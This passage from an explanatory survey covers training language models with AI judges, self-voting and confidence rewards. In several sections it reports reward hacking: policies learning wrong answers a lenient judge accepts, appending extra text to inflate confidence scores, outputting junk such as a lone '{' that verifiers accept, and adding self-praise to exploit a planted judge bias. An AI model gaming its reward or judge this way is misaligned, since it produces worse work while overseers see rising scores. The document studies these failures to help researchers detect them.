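| AI labels from a larger model | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels from a model of the same size | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scores from a model of the same size | 74% | 66% |

In direct comparisons, annotators chose the summariser trained on human labels and the one trained on the larger model's labels equally often. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Both kinds of training also made summaries longer, which can sway annotators, but both summarisers still beat the original model after a correction for length.

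The 68 percent result suggests that a judge can help without being larger than the policy. But the judge in that experiment had general instruction training, while the summariser had learned from Reddit summaries. In the direct-scoring experiment on helpful conversation, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and annotators still preferred the trained version 66 percent of the time. Direct scoring also won 60 percent of head-to-head comparisons with the reward model on summaries. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them.

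The judge stayed fixed in those experiments. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both policy and judge, so the judge changed along with the policy. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each one out of five, three times. Its instructions were to add a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity, much like a rubric with equal weights. The researchers paired the best and worst responses to each prompt and trained the next version of the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

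Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then to 20.4 percent. The first round used only seed data, which consisted of 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 model-written evaluations that the researchers kept for their agreement with human rankings. The gains in the second and third rounds, which together doubled the win rate, therefore came from self-judging. The model also became better at judging.

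The gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. GPT-4 judged which responses won on this benchmark, so part of the improvement may reflect preferences that language models share.

### Self-judging where a program can check the result

Preference tests show whether people or models like a response, but they don't show whether a judge can reward correct answers. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, tested this with a method called RLSR on problems whose answers a program could also check. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, using verdicts from a fixed copy of the model as the reward. The judge saw the question and the final answer, but not the reasoning or a reference solution, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

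One task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the player can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. The researchers tried four versions of the judge's instructions. With the three looser versions, the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward rose while its true performance fell behind. With the most explicit version, performance rose by about 20 percent, about as much as when a formal checker supplied the reward, and the two training curves had a similar shape.

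This is strong evidence that a judge can replace an outcome check on Countdown, but the researchers used the formal checker to find out which instructions worked. On a task without one, they would have seen four rising reward curves and had no easy way to tell which to trust.

The other task was integration. In a preliminary test on simpler integrals with known solutions, the judge accepted about 10 percent of wrong answers and rejected about 10 percent of correct ones, but the policy still improved. The researchers then had the model generate 9,000 practice problems and judge its own solutions to them. It scored 43 percent on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, which they reported as an 8 percent improvement. GPT-4o scored 42 percent, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead means little.

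On this task, at least, a judge could improve a policy that was better at math than the judge was. GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning models. Training raised the Qwen model's score from 50 to 67 percent, a gain of more than three problems on the exam. The score was still rising when the researchers stopped because of the cost.

### Judging whether an agent finished its task

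Web agents often lack a formal checker because a developer would need to write a separate check for each request, such as adding a red jacket to a shopper's wish list or finding the driving distance to an airport. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to judge whether the agent had completed the request.

After each attempt, the judge receives the original instruction, the list of actions the agent took and the code of the final web page. It doesn't receive earlier pages because they would make the input too long. The reward is 1 if the judge assigns a higher probability to "YES" than to "NO", and 0 otherwise.

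The training algorithm treats this reward exactly like an outcome reward, but its errors can have more causes. An outcome check such as a database query can test for the wrong thing, but it reads the database accurately. The judge in WebRL can also misread the page or miss something that happened on an earlier one. The threshold also discards the judge's uncertainty, because an attempt the judge rates 51 percent likely to have succeeded earns the same reward as one it rates 99 percent likely.

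The judge also let Qi and colleagues train on tasks for which nobody had written a check. Their system used failed tasks as seeds for new ones, kept those of suitable difficulty and had GPT-4o remove tasks that the websites could not support. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five websites, rose from 4.8 to 42.4 percent. GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6 percent without this training. The comparison models are old, but the gain shows that training with a learned judge can greatly improve an agent that starts out failing almost every task.

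Better evidence can reduce the judge's errors. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for agents that operate software through its screen. In ProRe, the evaluator carries out small tasks in the live environment to find out what state the agent left it in. This brings the judge closer to an outcome check, because part of the evidence comes from testing the environment. SmartSnap trains the agent to collect screenshots that prove it completed the task, so the judge has less to review.

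ZeroGUI, another method in the survey, queries the judge several times and accepts an attempt only if every verdict is positive. If the judge accepts a failed attempt 20 percent of the time, three independent verdicts would all be wrong only 0.8 percent of the time. Requiring three positive verdicts would also reduce the share of successes accepted, for example from 90 percent to about 73 percent. But repeated verdicts from one model are not independent, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports this problem with majority votes on a benchmark for judges, where going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

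### Why a judge can teach its equal

The usual explanation for how a model can improve by learning from its own judgments is that checking a response can be easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. In Countdown, for example, there are 3,888 ways to combine four numbers two at a time with the basic operations of arithmetic, and a player may have to search through many of them to find a solution. Checking a proposed solution takes at most three calculations and a check of which numbers were used.

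In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the small models in the FLAN-T5 family were better at judging text than at writing it. Each model wrote sentences that had to include given ideas, such as a dog, a frisbee, catching and throwing, and then judged whether its sentences included them. At every size, the models judged more accurately than they wrote, by about 15 percent for the smaller ones.

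Comparing the judge's accuracy with the writer's can mislead, though. If the writer fails on 60 percent of its sentences, a judge that rejects every sentence is right 60 percent of the time, while the writer succeeds only 40 percent. The judge would appear better than the writer, but its rewards could not improve the writer because they would be the same for every sentence.

A useful judge has to accept correct responses more often than wrong ones. With a yes-or-no reward, correct responses then receive a higher average reward, so training on average pushes the policy towards them. Suppose the policy is right 40 percent of the time and the judge errs on 10 percent of both correct and wrong responses, as in the preliminary integration test. The judge then accepts 42 percent of all responses (36 percent that are correct and 6 percent that are wrong), so about 86 percent of the responses it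 rewards are correct. The policy can learn from these rewards even if the judge could not have solved most of the problems itself.

The calculation assumes that the judge's error rate stays constant. The rate may rise during training, because the judge may accept one kind of wrong answer almost every time, and training will make that kind more common.

### When checking is no easier

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap changes with the problem, the judge and the model being judged. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o both solve problems and judge the solutions, without showing the judges reference answers. The set included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems.

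Stronger models' errors were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas a strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently to the wrong result.

The effect on a reward would be large. If each model is right half the time and the judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers, about 75 percent of the weaker model's accepted answers would be correct, but only about 53 percent of the stronger model's, compared with 50 percent without a judge.

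A policy gets stronger during training while a fixed judge does not, so the policy's remaining errors may become harder for the judge to catch. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model at different stages, and they used the verdicts to filter answers, not for training. But the preliminary integration test in Simonds and colleagues fits this pattern, since the rate at which the judge wrongly accepted answers rose gradually during training. In the full self-judging experiment, progress eventually stopped, and the researchers suspected that the fixed judge was limiting it.

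Their success with GPT-4o as a weaker judge seems to suggest the opposite, but integration is an unusually favourable case. Finding an integral may take ingenuity, while checking it only requires differentiation, which is routine. Many other problems have no such easy check. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were judging. On hard problems, when a judge rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake 39 percent of the time. More capable judges did not help much on hard mathematics problems, where their accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

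A judge that works this way can penalise a policy for surpassing it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a version of this for yes-or-no questions in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 such questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. A model that gets the same 84 right and six more scores 94, because it shares the judge's other ten mistakes, while a perfect model scores only 84. Using these scores as rewards would teach the policy to reproduce the judge's errors.

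Dorner and colleagues show that even very high agreement with gold labels, which developers often report in defense of a judge, guarantees little. If a policy is already right 90 percent of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the gold labels 90 percent of the time, but the policy would learn nothing from it under GRPO because every answer gets the same reward.

Their main result concerns how far a judge can reduce the need for gold labels when developers measure a model's accuracy. Developers can have a judge grade a large number of responses, compare a small sample of its verdicts with gold labels, and correct the total for the judge's bias. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true scores:

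largest possible reduction factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of at most 2. A team that would have needed 1,000 gold labels still needs at least 500, however many verdicts it collects. In experiments with real models, the reduction was often smaller.

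The bound applies to measurement. A judge used to train a policy only has to favour correct answers on average, but accurate measurement also requires knowing how often the judge is wrong. A team could therefore improve an agent with a judge no better than the agent and still need hundreds of gold labels to measure the improvement. Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, such as integration, where differentiating the answer checks it.

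## Rewarding a model's agreement with itself and its confidence

Majority votes and confidence scores are forms of AI feedback that don't need a judge to read every response or developers to write good instructions for one. They use only the policy's own outputs, measuring how often its answers agree or how confident it is in each word. This can work because a model's correct answers are often the ones it repeats and writes with confidence, but neither signal checks whether an answer is correct.

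### Letting the model vote on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had models label their own training problems by majority vote. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, without seeing the answers. For each question:

1. The policy writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
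2. The most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as if it were a gold label.
3. Responses with this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the responses.

The policy generates a new set of votes each time the question recurs, so the pseudo-label can change during training. An answer can win with half of the votes or fewer.

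This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. On MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, close to the result of training on the same questions with their gold answers. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6 to 10 percent on AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

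The AIME result is surprising because only 37 percent of the initial votes were right. But Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. A weak model's mistakes are widely scattered, so when the vote picks a wrong answer, most wrong answers don't match it and still correctly get a reward of 0.

This figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 64 responses share one wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are scattered mistakes. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, so those 10 responses get a reward of 1 and the other 54 get 0. The reward is right for the 50 scattered mistakes, which are 78 percent of the responses, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and the correct responses get 0.

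Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish responses within the limit of 3,072 tokens, or word pieces. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 25.9 percent accuracy, with responses averaging 2,339 tokens. After training, it scored 71.2 percent with an average of 624 tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy rose less, from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

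### Using confidence as the reward

Voting needs short final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this requirement with a method called Intuitor, which rewards the policy for being confident throughout its response. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from uniform:

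self-certainty = −(1 / (*n* × *V*)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(*V* × *p*ᵢⱼ)

*n* is the number of tokens in the response, *V* is the vocabulary size, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of token *j* at position *i*. The score is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's own, averaged over the positions in the response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where each token has a probability of 0.25 scores 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score about 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 2.08. GRPO then favours the responses with the highest scores in their group.

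The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with each of three rewards. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% |
| Match with the gold answer | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| Match with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training with voting came within a point of training with gold answers on both tests, and self-certainty was slightly behind. After just ten training steps, self-certainty was ahead of gold answers, possibly because it grades every response, whereas a yes-or-no reward gives no signal when every response in a group fails.

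The model that measures confidence has to change along with the policy. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues measured confidence with a fixed copy of the starting model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The fixed copy assigned very high confidence to this extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy prevented this in their experiments.

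### Writing the problems as well

Some systems don't need a supply of questions either. In R-Zero, one of the systems covered in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), one model writes problems and another solves them, with the solver's majority vote as the answer key. The problem-writer receives the highest reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50 percent, and a penalty for repeating problems.

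Absolute Zero also writes its own tasks, but it gets the correct answers by running code, an outside check that R-Zero lacks. R-Zero's problem-writer also targets the questions on which the vote is least secure. When half of the solver's answers agree, the vote produces a label whether the problem is just within the solver's reach or is badly worded and has no single answer.

### Why agreement grows even when it is wrong

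He and colleagues show what voting does to a policy by applying the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Responses with the most common answer have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling the total to one. All others have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If the most common answer has a total probability of *p*, one full update changes it to

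*p*′ = *p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one full update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. He et al. call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on what the model already preferred. They prove that the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer if that answer stays the majority answer and every update makes it more likely. They also extend the analysis to rewards based on confidence.

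The calculation treats each updated policy as the reference for the next update. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, *p* would stop at 0.64. A fixed reference offers little protection in practice, because training runs use much weaker penalties. Intuitor's default β of 0.005 gives a factor of e^200.

The proof also assumes that the majority vote on each problem never changes, which isn't always true. In one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, the average accuracy of single responses ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the initial votes. If training had only made the model give its initial majority answers more often, single responses could at most have matched the accuracy of those votes, so the majority answer must have changed on some problems. Problems share the model's weights, so training on one can change the vote on another.

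Training on one problem at a time removes this influence. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding confident responses. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

### The rise and the collapse

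In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on other problems. At first, accuracy rose as quickly as with gold answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on gold answers kept improving the model.

By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward because the answers always match. Researchers use the term "collapse" for this stage, in which the proxy reward stays high while accuracy falls.

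He and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On three sets of competition problems, training by vote initially matched or beat training on gold answers. Later, accuracy declined while the voting reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five different rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

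The five rewards failed in three ways. Accuracy declined gradually with majority voting and self-certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses shorter, because this probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores less than 0.00003.

Two rewards for low entropy, meaning low model uncertainty, led the model to repeat itself. Both average over the response, so the policy can raise its score by adding predictable text. Suppose a response has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Adding 80 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average log-probability from −0.69 to −0.15 without improving the answer.

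The starting model also affects when collapse happens. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps of training by vote and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek's reasoning stayed stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training on gold answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses as a low-compute test of whether it is worth training. They list the test as needing no gold labels, but it does need them, because they define collapse by how often the reward matches the one a gold answer would give.

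Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so labelling 1 percent of the training problems was enough to find a good stopping point. Another remedy, which needs no gold labels, is to train only on the one-third of problems where the model's answers initially agreed most. This prevented collapse over three passes and brought accuracy close to that of gold-label training on the full set.

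The third remedy is to have the starting model vote once and keep its answers as fixed labels. This was about as accurate as repeated voting and much more stable. The policy can't exploit fixed labels in the same way as the fixed scorer with which Intuitor failed. A fixed scorer has to rate whatever new text the policy writes, so the policy can look for text that the scorer overrates. A stored answer can be wrong, but the policy can't change which answer is rewarded.

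### Why more problems make collapse more likely

In experiments by He and colleagues, more training data made the model less robust, although it usually has the opposite effect. They trained on subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

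Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set of problems can soon reach unanimous answers. Every response then gets the same reward, so learning stops before the policy has changed much. With a large set, the model keeps getting new problems on which its answers still disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem may be easier than reaching agreement on each one. Measurements by He and colleagues fit this account. With 512 problems, the policy moved about twice as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as with 32.

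Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a mathematical theory. In its simplest version, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy answers plus with probability *p*, gives three answers, and earns a reward for each one that matches the majority. A plus answer is in the majority if at least one of the other two is also plus, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)². For a minus answer the probability is 1 − *p*². The difference between them is 2*p* − 1, and the average push on the log-odds of answering plus is

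*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

This drift is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so on a single problem it only sharpens the model's answers towards the current majority answer. The drift shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

Training can collapse onto the same answer for every problem only if something links the problems. Ding's model links them with a shared direction, a change to the weights that moves all problems towards the same answer, such as a general bias towards plus. When half of the problems lean each way by the same amount, their pushes on the shared direction cancel. For example, if the probabilities of plus are 0.60 and 0.40, the drifts are +0.048 and −0.048. If chance raises the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the drifts become about +0.057 and −0.039, so the total push is positive and the bias towards plus grows.

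This feedback works only while problems are undecided, with *p* between about 0.21 and 0.79. If the groups stand at 0.90 and 0.10 and chance moves them to 0.91 and 0.11, the total push is negative and the bias shrinks. The outcome therefore depends on whether the problems make up their minds before the shared bias takes over. With *N* problems, each one's own parameter gets 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared direction collects the signal from all of them. A larger training set slows down the individual problems and gives the bias more time to grow. Collapse begins at a critical number of problems of about

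*N*_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(*F*_max / *F*_start))

where δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the process, and λ is how strongly the shared direction affects each problem. *F*_max is the largest possible drift, about 0.096, and *F*_start is the drift at the model's initial confidence. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter, while a more confident starting model can handle more problems.

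Simulations of this model agreed well with the formula. With λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38, the critical number was 536. This is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but Ding chose the value of λ, and nobody has measured its equivalent in a language model.

Ding then tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version of the network collapsed more often when it was trained on more problems. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

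A second version had a constraint that removed the shared direction, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. The constraint might have helped only because it builds into the network the fact that swapping the two halves of the input always reverses the right answer in this task. But when Ding kept the constraint and added a strong shared bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

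The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions based on measurements taken before training were right in 71 percent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 percent. The predictions ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often collapse occurred. In one condition, the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared bias, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that the theory treats the links between problems as fixed, but they change as the network learns.

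Ding also tried a remedy that the theory suggested, rewarding the network for keeping its answers balanced between plus and minus. The network no longer gave one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another rule unrelated to the task.

### Training on a small test set

The results on small training sets suggest that these rewards are safer when a team with a few dozen unlabelled problems trains on just those problems, which is the use Zuo and colleagues had in mind. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, training remained stable, and accuracy improved both on those problems and on a separate set.

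They then trained the model on 32 problems chosen so that its initial vote was almost always wrong. Accuracy on two other sets of problems still improved. The labels can't have taught the model the right answers, so it must have learned something else, perhaps a better way of laying out its work. On the 32 problems, the votes stayed wrong and agreement grew, so the method is of little use to a team that wants the answers to those problems.

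More votes would not correct these labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, or that answer may be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, a vote of three responses is wrong about 35 percent of the time, and a vote of 33 is wrong about 12 percent of the time. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, a vote of three is wrong about 65 percent of the time, and a vote of 33 about 88 percent. More votes then make the wrong label more likely, and telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the votes.

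Wang, Wang and colleagues observed this on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8 percent accuracy. During training, agreement among its answers rose to almost 100 percent, but nearly all of its pseudo-labels were wrong and its accuracy fell to zero. A small training set therefore doesn't protect a model that starts out with the wrong answers.

Their own method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of models and benchmarks. It collapsed in 2, compared with 3 for TTRL and 11 for a method that rewards low entropy. The added caution reduces the damage from unlucky samples, but the researchers do not claim that it corrects votes that are wrong because the model itself is wrong.

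Other recent methods have the same limit. *TTVS* (2026) keeps the majority vote as its reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong so that the policy can rule them out. Requiring strong agreement filters out weak votes, but a wrong answer can still pass if the model gives it often enough. *MS-TTRL* (October 2026) notes that most such methods still depend on how often the model gives an answer.

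### Agreement at each turn of an agent's work

All of these experiments used problems that a model answers in one response. An agent that searches for information may take several turns before it answers, and a vote on the final answer doesn't show which searches helped. IGPO, a method that requires a gold answer, rewards each turn by how much it raises the model's probability of that answer. If a search raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5, that turn earns credit for the increase.

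*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), or SIOP, assigns credit to turns without using a gold answer. It clusters the agent's own answers and uses the clusters as references, so there can be several reference answers rather than one. It also adjusts for how reliable these references seem. A useful search can then earn a reward even if the agent later makes a mistake, but so can a search that leads towards a common wrong answer.

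In tests, the turn-by-turn reward raised the average score on questions that require facts from several sources, but not on questions where one fact is enough. The score was F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the gold answer. On the four sets of multi-source questions, the average was 0.39 with the reward and 0.36 without it. On the three sets of single-fact questions, it was 0.52 either way.

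## How training exploits errors in AI judges

Using a separate judge avoids rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, but the judge makes errors that training can exploit.

### Why optimisation climbs the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

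Bias is whatever the judge consistently overvalues or undervalues, such as length or flattery. Noise varies at random from one judgment to the next.

Random errors in a judge's scores slow training but do little lasting damage. They may raise a response's score in one group and lower a similar response's score in the next, so their effects roughly cancel over many groups. A bias that raises every score equally does no harm under GRPO either, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Biases are harmful when they favour some responses over others. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to any response that praises itself. A self-praising response worth 0.3 then scores 0.8 and beats a plain one worth 0.7, so training makes self-praise more likely.

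The policy can raise its score by improving its output or by exploiting the judge's bias, and training reinforces both. Real improvements may be easy to find early on, but they become harder to find later, while a sentence of self-praise remains easy to add. Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as the point where average bias is rising and average true quality is flat or falling.

In ordinary training, nobody can separate the reward a response earns for its quality from the reward it earns by exploiting the judge's bias. The researchers therefore built CHERRL, a test environment that plants a known bias in the reward. One judge scores each response against a rubric, and another adds 0.5 if it detects the planted feature. The researchers train the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and track each part separately. They treat the rubric score as the true quality, although it is also a model's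 judgment.

The researchers planted four biases, one at a time, in training on instruction-following and on health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They counted hacking as starting at the step when both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had passed set thresholds.

| Training task | Planted bias in favour of | Hacking starts at step | Early link with success (odds ratio) |
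|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The last column compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. Self-praise was much more common in unsuccessful responses, so training for quality initially discouraged it. Blessing phrases and particular words were about equally common in both kinds of response, and the policy exploited them much sooner. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern held when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.

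The self-praise bias took the longest to find and did the most damage. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy scored 42.8 before training. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. A developer who tested the judge with a 200-step run would have missed this bias.

### Predicting which flaw training finds first

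Real judges have many flaws, and a policy may never find most of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. They submitted 14 kinds of junk, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted "{" on 85 percent of 471 problems. xVerify-0.5B, a much smaller model built for checking answers, accepted each junk string on at most 0.4 percent.

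Training can reinforce a junk answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it can expect at each step:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

Suppose training uses 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 1 percent of responses and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time yields about 2.3 rewards per step. One that appears in 3 percent and that the judge accepts 40 percent of the time yields about 3.1. The policy should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is less than half as likely to accept it.

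To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges. On its own, the model wrote junk in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included each junk pattern at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's production rate alone did so in 2.

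Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well. A pattern with twice the exposure took hold in about half as many steps.

Every case of exploitation occurred in training on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of all responses to these problems, compared with about 65 percent on easy ones. GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly, so junk responses that the judges accepted were reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

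For training to reinforce a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the policy's other responses. A junk answer that the judge accepts 40 percent of the time does better than average on the hard problems and worse than average on the easy ones. This gives developers an awkward choice, because the policy also learns the most from correct answers to hard problems. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

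The common precaution of choosing the most accurate judge looks weak in these experiments. Of two closely related judges, the one with 97.9 percent accuracy was open to exploitation in all three hard-problem runs, while the one with 93.3 percent accuracy was open to it in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63 percent of problems, and the other did so on 13 percent.

The other precaution is to block an exploit once someone notices it. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to a different pattern, and exploitation started only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

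The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers had to teach the policy the junk patterns. Without that preparation, it exploited nothing in 300 steps. Exposure can also rank only patterns that someone thought to test.

### When the judge misreads the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that training exploited judges' errors even though no flaws had been planted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using the weighted share of rubric criteria met as the reward. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses but had no influence on training.

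Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
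|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent new gains were errors, according to the panel. The figures cover only new credits, so the judge was not necessarily wrong about 65 percent of all criteria. The problem also occurred in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the share of new credits in medicine that the panel rejected again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

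Results were similar on HealthBench, which a different model graded. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.6 at step 450.

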